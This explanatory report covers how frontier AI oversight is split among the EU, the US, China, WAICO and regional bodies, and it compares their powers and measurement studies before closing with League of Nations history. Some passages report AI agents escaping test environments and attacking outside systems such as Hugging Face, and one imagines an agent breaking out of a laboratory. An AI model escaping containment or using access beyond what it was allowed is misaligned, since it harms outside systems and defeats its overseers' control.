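# Fragmentation of international AI oversight among regional and bloc-level regimes

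## What does it mean to divide oversight of frontier AI among blocs?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems developers build on them. No single international authority oversees it. The European Union (EU), the United States and China each apply their own rules, other states join them in alliances and clubs, and the United Nations (UN) offers discussion and scientific advice but no binding rules. International relations scholars call this fragmentation. They have debated for decades whether it strengthens or weakens cooperation, mostly in security, trade and the environment, and the vocabulary for AI comes largely from those fields.

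### Frontier AI and the tasks of oversight

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of frontier AI in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They applied the term to highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They chose the word "could" because many of the precautions they propose apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones. A program that only designs toxic molecules, for example, calls for more targeted law.

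More recent definitions compare a model with its competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, also goes by capability and includes leading models in specialised domains. Legislators tend to prefer a numerical threshold. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, but it is only a proxy. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that better data or algorithms can produce a leading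 model with less computing power. Two blocs with identical safety rules would still oversee different companies if they defined frontier AI differently.

Oversight of frontier AI consists of setting rules, checking whether developers keep them, and acting when they do not. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a building block for each task: processes for writing safety standards, registration and reporting duties that show regulators what developers are doing, and mechanisms for securing compliance, which might include penalties or licences. One institution can perform all of these tasks, or several can share them, and some may go undone. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve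 humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two presidents had agreed on a rule but had announced no arrangement for checking compliance or responding to a breach.

Verification is also a weak point within individual states. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Governments that cannot examine their own developers have little evidence to share with other members of a bloc, which limits what the bloc can do.

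Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, gives the standard reasons for looking beyond national law: the technology crosses borders easily, and companies can move to more permissive jurisdictions, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. He adds a less familiar reason, which is that a few firms in a few jurisdictions control computing power, cloud services, and model development and deployment, so most governments have no direct authority over decisions that affect their citizens. National law still has force where a state controls a bottleneck, as the United States does with its export controls on advanced chips, but few states are in that position. International cooperation has not filled the gap either. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that the seven members of the G7 group of rich democracies belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about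 a hundred states belonged to none.

### Regimes, regime complexes and fragmentation

A regime is the set of rules, norms and decision procedures that a group of states accepts on one issue. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) bases its definition on that of the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who stressed that a regime makes states' expectations of one another converge. The rules may be explicit or implicit, and a regime need not have a headquarters or a staff.

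Many international issues are governed by several regimes at once. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) describes how this happened with seeds and plant genes. For most of history people treated these as a common heritage that anyone could use. During the twentieth century biotechnology made them more valuable, and firms and governments pressed for property rights. Rules developed in five places rather than through a single negotiation: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Convention on Biological Diversity. Each had its own forum and participants. Their rules overlapped, and nobody had agreed which should prevail in a conflict. Raustiala and Victor called a set of partly overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them a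 regime complex.

They expected politics inside a regime complex to differ from politics inside a single regime. Existing rules narrow what negotiators can agree later. States engage in forum shopping, taking a question to the institution whose rules suit them best. Contradictions appear where regimes meet, and diplomats often cover them with broad wording and work out its meaning in practice. Cihon and colleagues use a slightly tighter definition, which requires at least three regimes with overlapping membership and potentially troublesome interactions. Chesterman notes that scholars have since disputed whether the lack of hierarchy belongs in the definition. There is good reason to keep it, because once one body ranks above the rest, its rules prevail in a clash and states have much less to gain from forum shopping.

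Cihon and colleagues define fragmentation as a patchwork of institutions that deal with one issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. Centralisation, at the other end of the spectrum, puts the issue under a single umbrella body. Trade is fairly centralised because of the WTO. Environmental policy is far less so, with more than 700 multilateral agreements in force when Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues wrote *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (2009). They found hardly any issue on which all the relevant countries accepted the same framework, procedures and core commitments. Even the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had 193 parties at the time, did not include the United States or Somalia.

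Neither group of scholars equates fragmentation with failure, and its costs and benefits are disputed. Biermann and colleagues warn that the degree of fragmentation depends on how broadly one defines the issue. Oversight of AI as a whole, from hiring software to weapons, will look more fragmented than oversight of frontier models alone.

### Three kinds of fragmentation

Governance of two issues can work quite differently even if each has the same number of institutions. Biermann and colleagues therefore ask how closely those institutions are connected, whether their core norms conflict, and whether the main actors support the same institutions.

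| | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between institutions | One core institution, with the others closely tied to it | A core, with other institutions loosely tied to it | Separate and largely unrelated institutions |
| Core norms | Integrated | Not in conflict | In conflict |
| Main actors | All support the same institutions | Some stay outside but still cooperate | Major actors support different institutions |
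| Example | Ozone layer | Climate change | Plant genetic resources |

The ozone treaties are an example of synergistic fragmentation. Their core is the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and four later amendments added substances and procedures. Governments could ratify the protocol without ratifying the newest amendment, so membership varied by amendment, but all members shared the same core treaties. No significant institution on the issue existed outside this framework.

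In climate policy the connection was looser. Almost every state ratified the 1992 UN climate convention, but the United States stayed out of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which bound industrialised countries to limit their emissions. The United States remained a party to the convention, which was enough to prevent an open conflict between institutions. Biermann and colleagues call this cooperative fragmentation.

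The governance of plant genetic resources is the conflictive case. The biodiversity convention affirms states' sovereign rights over their biological resources, whereas the WTO's agreement on intellectual property strengthens patents and similar private rights. Developing and industrialised countries fought over both texts, and the United States did not ratify the convention. Regional and bilateral agreements then entrenched one approach or the other.

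Real cases mix these kinds of fragmentation, and climate policy had traces of all three even in 2009. A later review, *Governance Fragmentation* (Biermann, van Driel and colleagues, 2020), found that synergistic cases are rather exceptional. It also describes a study of forest governance in which institutions were compatible on the vague norm of sustainability but conflicted over concrete matters, such as the role of civil society. The same could easily happen with "safe AI", so every bloc endorsing that phrase would be weak evidence that their rules are compatible.

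### Regions and blocs

A regional regime draws its members from one part of the world, while a bloc-level regime draws them from states with a common political alignment or supply ties, wherever they are. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen international AI instruments and institutions, partly by their conditions of entry. It classed the EU's AI Act and the guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) as regional. But the G7's Hiroshima process has members in North America, Europe and Asia and admits them on the basis of shared values.

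A regional body groups states by geography, whether or not they trust each other, so it may have to manage rivalries among its own members. A bloc brings together states that already agree, which makes rules easier to write but leaves rivals outside. Its membership can also change when alignments do. Some organizations have features of both, such as the EU, which admits only European states and requires them to be democracies.

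Whether an organisation with open membership works as a general body or as a bloc will depend on which states join and whose interests it serves. WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025, would admit any sovereign state without requiring it to hold particular values. Guey and colleagues still see it as the start of a second pole in AI governance, organised around sovereignty and development, whereas the Western-led bodies emphasise rights and safety.

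Dividing oversight among regions or blocs also differs from dividing it by task. Biermann and colleagues cite the political scientists Zürn and Faude, who distinguish segmentary fragmentation, where institutions do similar work in different regions, from functional fragmentation, where they specialise. Oversight by three blocs that each write rules and inspect their own companies would be segmentary. If one world body wrote the rules and another inspected, the division would be functional, and no state would have to choose between blocs.

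### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement to describe is one general body, open to all states and with authority over the whole issue. Whether its rules are strict or thin, states have a single place to take a dispute. Scholars have suggested many models for AI oversight, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, but governments have been less enthusiastic. Chesterman writes that when UN members discussed the matter at their Summit of the Future in 2024, there was no appetite or money for an ambitious institution.

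Regional bodies can also work under a global one. For example, a European inspectorate might examine European developers and report to a world agency that set the minimum standard and could step in if the inspectorate failed. The institutions would share the work, but they would not form a regime complex in Raustiala and Victor's sense, because the world agency would rank above the others.

When rival blocs have no common body, each sets and checks its own rules, and no institution can settle a clash between them. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that regime-complex theory fits commercial AI, with its overlapping laws and standards bodies, but not strategic AI, which involves opposed structures such as American chip export controls and China's campaign for self-sufficiency. The definition in Cihon and colleagues supports this argument, since it would also exclude blocs with no members or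 forums in common. The separation of commercial from strategic AI is harder to defend. Chesterman cites the public dispute between the US Department of Defense and the developer Anthropic over military uses of Claude, a general-purpose model, as a sign that the civilian and military debates are merging.

The last arrangement is an agreement between the two leading powers, the United States and China, which needs no organisation or other members. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, using the Trump administration's name for all AI. They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). After his November meeting with Xi, Trump announced "joint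 guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. Such an agreement can coexist with rival blocs, and might restrain them on a few dangers while each regulates everything else in its own way.

### Stabilising and undermining

An arrangement stabilises global governance if its rules hold and cover the developers that matter, and if it does not increase rivalry among states. It undermines governance to the extent that the reverse happens. It should be compared with the alternatives states might realistically adopt, since a perfect world body is not one of them.

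Rules hold when states and companies follow them even at a disadvantage to themselves, for instance when a competitor is about to release a stronger model. Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the outputs of different regimes contradict one another, whether the regimes take steps to work together, and whether they fill gaps that no institution covers. These are useful early signs, because a company that operates in two blocs cannot obey contradictory rules. But they describe only the institutions, which would be of little use, however well coordinated, if developers ignored them.

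A regime's coverage depends more on which states join than on how many do. Biermann and colleagues recount that in the first years of the Montreal Protocol, only three of the thirteen developing countries whose use of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons appeared to be rising fastest had become parties. China and India agreed to ratify only after substantial changes to the treaty. For frontier AI, coverage depends on how many developers are included, so a single state that hosts several leading companies adds more than dozens that host none. Coverage is a narrow test that does not measure fairness. A pact between the United States and China could cover most frontier developers and give every other government no say.

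Rivalry grows when states respond to one another's moves by arming, seeking allies or withholding technology. Such balance-of-power behaviour aims to stop any rival from dominating, and it can continue even when the rivals share a common rule. The Straits Times reported that the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, four days before Bessent described the understanding on military AI. Bessent said the understanding would not change the two countries' competition for supremacy in AI.

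## Which blocs oversee frontier AI today, and how far do they differ?

As of December 2026 the EU has the broadest legal powers over frontier developers. The US federal government relies mostly on commitments that companies could abandon without penalty, and China regulates AI services when companies offer them to the public. Other bodies, such as the African Union and the UN, can advise and persuade but cannot order a company to do anything. All these institutions differ much less in the texts they publish than in the powers they hold.

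### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats general-purpose models separately from the products built with them. Its model rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the EU mainly oversees foreign companies, and its leverage depends on whether they want to do business in Europe.

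Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties depend on how much computation it used in training. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives two thresholds. A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose above 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model's cybersecurity. Systemic risks include loss of control over the model and risks to fundamental rights and safety, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers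 of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It would just cross the EU's upper threshold but fall well short of California's, which is ten times higher. The Commission is reviewing the EU threshold.

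The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers that the Commission's AI Office gained on that date as increasingly severe steps. The office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using an API or the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

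The Commission has begun with the mildest of these tools. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the European Commission said it prefers to assess compliance through technical talks with developers before using its formal powers. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, interprets them as a sign that active enforcement has begun. Some requests went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and concerned safety, security and external evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

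An investigation in October exposed a gap in the EU's rules for unreleased models. AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Punto Informatico reported in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers argued that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The companies may contest that reading in court. Even if the Commission wins, its authority over an unreleased model would often begin only after something had gone wrong.

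The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. It left the start of enforcement against general-purpose models unchanged and enlarged the AI Office's role. The office now has exclusive responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National authorities oversee most other systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendment therefore made EU oversight more centralised for frontier developers, which usually sell products built on their own models.

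### The United States

US federal policy selects models by what they can do. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Because the test is classified, a developer needs the government's help to learn whether its model is covered.

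The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nevertheless called it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment, and argued that it builds significant institutions under a voluntary label. That seems right about the government's knowledge, since an agency that has tested several leading models will understand them better than most foreign regulators can, although it has no new power to stop a release.

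Outsiders cannot easily judge the arrangement. In September 2026 a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking the administration to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Their concern was domestic transparency, but the secrecy also matters abroad, because a European or Japanese regulator has little reason to rely on an American test without knowing what it measured.

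On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control: safeguards during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The safeguards should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

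The Accord originally had no timetable. The companies agreed on one with administration officials on 3 December, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both meet the December deadline with audits that cannot be compared.

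The United States has some binding law on frontier AI. California's Senate Bill 53 placed transparency and incident-reporting duties on large frontier developers, and federal export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips. The administration has been much less willing to accept international rules. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

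### China

China's rules are binding but apply mainly to services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file information about its algorithms with the authorities. Providers must also use training data from lawful sources and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

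China's measures give the state a say before a public launch, which EU law does not generally do. But much of the scrutiny concerns content, and the 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public.

| | EU | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a developer under the rules | Training compute and access to the EU market | Cyber capability under the June order; a signature under the Accord | A generative AI service open to the public |
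| Outside scrutiny | The AI Office can impose an evaluation | Optional government access; an auditor that the company hires | Security assessment and algorithm filing for many public services |
| Models that a company keeps in-house | Duty to notify the Commission of the most advanced models; the Act's wider reach is in dispute | Voluntary commitments that cover training | Exempt from the 2023 measures |
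| Penalty | Fines, restriction or withdrawal | None under the order or the Accord | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws |

The Accord has the least legal force but reaches furthest into development, because its controls are supposed to operate during training. The EU and China can compel more, but their strongest powers begin when a company offers something to the public. A developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research could therefore escape most binding oversight in all three jurisdictions, and merging the three rulebooks would not close that gap.

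### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Serbia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also joined soon after the ceremony.

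SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists 37 WAICO members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes no G7 or EU members, and India is also absent. It includes seven members of ASEAN, so joining WAICO does not require a state to leave its regional body.

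A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Its three stated tasks are to build AI capacity through training, joint research and technology cooperation, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the UN's role in AI governance. SESEC's summary of the agreement mentions risk and safety as aims but describes no power to inspect a developer, license a model or punish a breach. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so WAICO could take on a technical or safety role later. For now it is a development and trade forum, and China is its only member with leading frontier developers.

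WAICO could still affect oversight indirectly, because a government that receives models, training and technical advice through it may end up using the standards that come with them. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and does not settle whether WAICO's open membership will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. Most members have limited technical capacity of their own, which makes adoption of those standards more plausible, though large members such as Brazil and Indonesia have other suppliers.

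### Regional and universal bodies

Of the remaining instruments, only the Council of Europe's convention on AI creates binding international obligations. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its convention commits the states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law in connection with AI. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU become a party, and its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the convention's text. The convention binds governments, so it affects developers only through the laws those governments adopt.

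ASEAN's guide on AI governance and ethics is voluntary. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 sets priorities for its 55 member states and leaves legislation to them. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. Neither can bind a state or a company. Signatories to the American-led *Pax Silica Declaration* cooperate on AI supply chains but do not examine developers.

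### Three attempts to measure the division

Guey and colleagues tried to put numbers on how far such instruments diverge. They coded the emphasis that each of their fifteen cases gives to several families of principles, with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each family, and combined five of these scores in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU AI Act scores −2.0, the lowest score possible. The only way to get that score is zero for sovereignty, development and openness, and full marks for rights and safety, or 0 − (1 + 1). WAICO scores +2.0, which several combinations could produce. Full marks for the first three families and half marks for rights and safety give 3 − 1 = 2. So do full marks for the first three and for safety with zero for rights, or full marks for sovereignty and development with zero for everything else. Guey and colleagues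 print only the total, so readers can't tell from it whether WAICO neglects safety or only rights. This matters a great deal for frontier AI, because governments that disagree about free speech might still agree to test models for dangerous capabilities.

Zero is also not a neutral midpoint on this scale, because the scale has three positive terms and two negative ones. Scores run from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full emphasis to all five families would score +1. The table below also includes breadth of membership and formalisation. Breadth runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. Formalisation gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

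| Instrument | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| UN panel and dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| African Union strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Guey and colleagues finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the WAICO agreement, so they coded the organisation from its proposed design. By their own criteria, its formalisation score should now be higher, because it has a founding agreement, a secretariat and a list of members. Its orientation score also needs reassessing, because they compared a statement of intent with a long regulation and, as they acknowledge, early declarations tend to be less specific than mature law.

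Before the signing, they also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, impose no political conditions on entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, which admits states on the basis of democratic values. The membership list so far fits the first prediction, and SESEC reports that any state can join. Only a few states, among them Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, belong to both organisations.

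This supports the idea of a second pole but does not show how divided the whole field is. Guey and colleagues chose their cases to include Western, universal, regional and China-led instruments, and a sample chosen this way is likely to show distinct clusters. They also did not formally test whether other coders would assign the same scores.

A larger inventory helps with the problem of selection. Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Guey and colleagues' summary, the study found that these institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe, and differ only weakly in function. This last finding suggests that many institutions do similar work for different members, which is closer to segmentary than to functional fragmentation. The study mapped how institutions relate to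 each other but did not compare their values, and its data end before the newest bodies appeared.

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) describes the third project, a Cambridge study of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, NATO, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. Turobov and his colleagues had expected institutions to split along geopolitical lines. Instead, they found that very different bodies had arrived at similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, but chose different ways to pursue them. Turobov calls this functional equivalence.

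Turobov's main example is transparency. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) economies emphasise human officials who authorise the use of AI. ASEAN emphasises telling people when an AI system affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local cultures, and the G20 relies on shared principles. He argues that all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct AI decisions. If he is right, governments could recognise each other's safeguards without first agreeing on identical laws, which would make a divided system much easier to connect.

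*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), an earlier part of the project, shows how the researchers reached this view. They studied 327 of these documents: 72 from APEC, 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. They used a language model for a first round of coding, checked quotations by hand, developed the themes themselves and then mapped the links between them. All four bodies shared ten core themes, including the digital economy, education, gender equality, work and climate policy. None of the ten is specific to frontier models, so two governments can agree on all of them and still disagree about who may inspect a model before release.

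All three projects describe many institutions with no single authority above them, and they agree that these institutions address much of the same subject matter. Guey and colleagues see poles where Turobov sees convergence partly because they measured different things. An African Union text that discusses accountability but gives most space to development would count as evidence of shared priorities in the Cambridge study and fall on the development side of Guey's index, so both descriptions could be accurate.

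### Why similar texts do not mean similar enforcement

None of these methods measures what happens to a developer that breaks a rule. Texts are a poor guide even to what their drafters mean. Guey and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of 84 ethics guidelines, which appeared to agree on a few principles but differed widely on what those principles meant and how to apply them. The Cambridge project has a similar problem. Turobov writes that ASEAN "mandates" disclosure, but ASEAN's guide is voluntary, and his 2025 report with Coyle and Harding describes the association's methods as voluntary standards and user notifications. Southeast Asian citizens' ability to contest a decision in practice depends on national law and the officials who apply it.

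The three regimes would respond differently to an escaped AI agent, though a researcher coding them could reasonably record a concern for safety in all three. The Accord commits its signatories to controls against models that access systems in unintended ways, the EU treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and WAICO aims to promote safe and secure AI. If an agent broke out of a laboratory tomorrow and damaged a European company, the AI Office could demand information from its developer and, if the Office's reading of the law is upheld, impose a fine. Under the Accord, the developer's own team, auditor and board committee would handle the matter, while WAICO would have no procedure to start.

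Strong legal powers do not guarantee enforcement either. Christoph describes the AI Office unit for the most advanced models as small, and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An office that depends on developers for both documents and expertise may find it hard to justify a withdrawal order, even if the Act permits one. In the United States, by contrast, government testers might gain considerable influence through a framework that carries no penalties and that other governments have not seen.

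## Why did the founders of the League and the UN argue over regional security bodies?

The founders of the League of Nations (1920) and the United Nations (1945) disagreed about which states would fight for one another. A general security body asks all its members to defend any victim of aggression, and many governments doubted that distant countries would do so. The main argument for regional bodies is that neighbours have more at stake, but the strongest neighbour may end up running the region. The dispute ran from 1917 to 1945 and produced four articles of the UN Charter that still set the terms on which regional bodies may use force.

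### A community of power, with an exception

President Woodrow Wilson argued for a general body in January 1917, a few months before the United States entered the First World War. In *A World League for Peace* (Wilson, 1917), he asked the Senate whether the war was a struggle for a secure peace or only for a new balance of power, which he doubted anyone could keep stable. He proposed instead a "community of power" whose members would combine so much force that no nation or probable group of nations could withstand them. Scholars later called this collective security, in which all members promise to act against an aggressor among them.

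Many Americans feared that foreign alliances would draw them into competition with other countries. Wilson argued that a league of all nations would avoid this because it would have no outsiders to compete with. He also presented the plan as an extension of American policy. The Monroe Doctrine of 1823 had warned European powers not to colonise or interfere in the Americas, and Wilson wanted every nation to adopt it as a ban on extending control over others. Latin Americans had reason to read the doctrine differently, since his predecessors had used it to justify intervention in the region and US marines were then occupying Haiti and the Dominican Republic.

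The League's founding treaty, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, turned Wilson's idea into duties of varying strength. Under Article 10, members undertook to respect each other's territory and independence and to preserve them against outside aggression. Under Article 16, if a member went to war without first trying the Covenant's procedures for settling disputes, the other members had to treat this as an act of war against themselves and immediately cut off trade and finance with it. Military help was less certain, because the League's Council could only recommend what forces each member should contribute.

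Members also promised, in Article 20, to make no agreements inconsistent with the Covenant. Article 21 then protected "regional understandings like the Monroe doctrine". Wilson needed this clause to win over the US Senate, but the clause did not define a regional understanding or assign anyone to decide whether one was compatible with the Covenant. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's reservations to the treaty, reproduced in Arizona State University's *Covenant of League of Nations and Lodge Reservations* (2021), would have given the United States sole power to interpret the Monroe Doctrine and barred the League from inquiring into any question that the United States thought related to it. The Senate still rejected the treaty, and the United States never joined the League, but the exception stayed in the Covenant.

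Other powers could use Article 21 too. Mitchell (2021), in *Monroe's Shadow*, argues that it raised the possibility of a world divided into "great spaces", each with its own internal order, and that Japan had long wanted such a sphere in Asia. The clause could mean that outsiders should keep out of a region, or that its strongest state could do as it liked there. In February 1933 the League's Assembly found against Japan over its seizure of Manchuria. Japan announced its withdrawal a month later, complaining that the Assembly had failed to grasp realities in the Far East. Supporters of a general body feared that states would use claims of regional knowledge in this way to exclude everyone else's judgement.

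### What Locarno did to the general guarantee

League members soon began to reconsider their open-ended duties. In 1921 the Assembly proposed amendments that would have let the Council postpone sanctions for particular members, but too few governments ratified them. In 1924 the Assembly took the opposite approach with the Geneva Protocol, which would have required arbitration of every dispute and strengthened the sanctions against any state that refused arbitration. Arthur Henderson, a Labour politician who had helped to draft the Protocol, told the British House of Commons that delegates of 47 nations had recommended it and 17 nations had signed it (Henderson, 1925, *HC Deb 24 March 1925 vol 182 cc291-309*).

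Britain's new Conservative government refused to sign the Protocol. The foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, complained that it was designed for states with land frontiers and neglected a naval empire scattered across the world. He also doubted that it would replace regional pacts, telling the Commons that other governments had never meant to give up their local alliances and expected to add more under the Protocol, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 24 March 1925 vol 182 cc309-13* (1925). His own policy, as he had told the League Council in Geneva, was to supplement the Covenant with special arrangements for special needs, according to Papers Past's *Protocol Rejected*.

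Henderson called this a return to the "discredited and dangerous policy of separate and limited alliances". Edvard Beneš, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, defended the Protocol and said that all small nations were longing for it, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. Small states had good reason to prefer a general promise, because a great power making special arrangements might leave them out.

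The special arrangement that followed was the Locarno settlement of October 1925. Its main treaty, reproduced in Harvard Law School's *Treaty of Mutual Guarantee Between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy* (1925), guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium and the demilitarised zone in the Rhineland. A country that believed another had broken the treaty would take the matter to the League Council. If the Council agreed, the other signatories had to come to the victim's aid immediately. If the breach was flagrant, each signatory had to help before the Council ruled, once it had judged for itself that the attack was unprovoked and needed immediate action. The treaty was to last until the Council decided, by a two-thirds majority, that the League gave the signatories enough protection.

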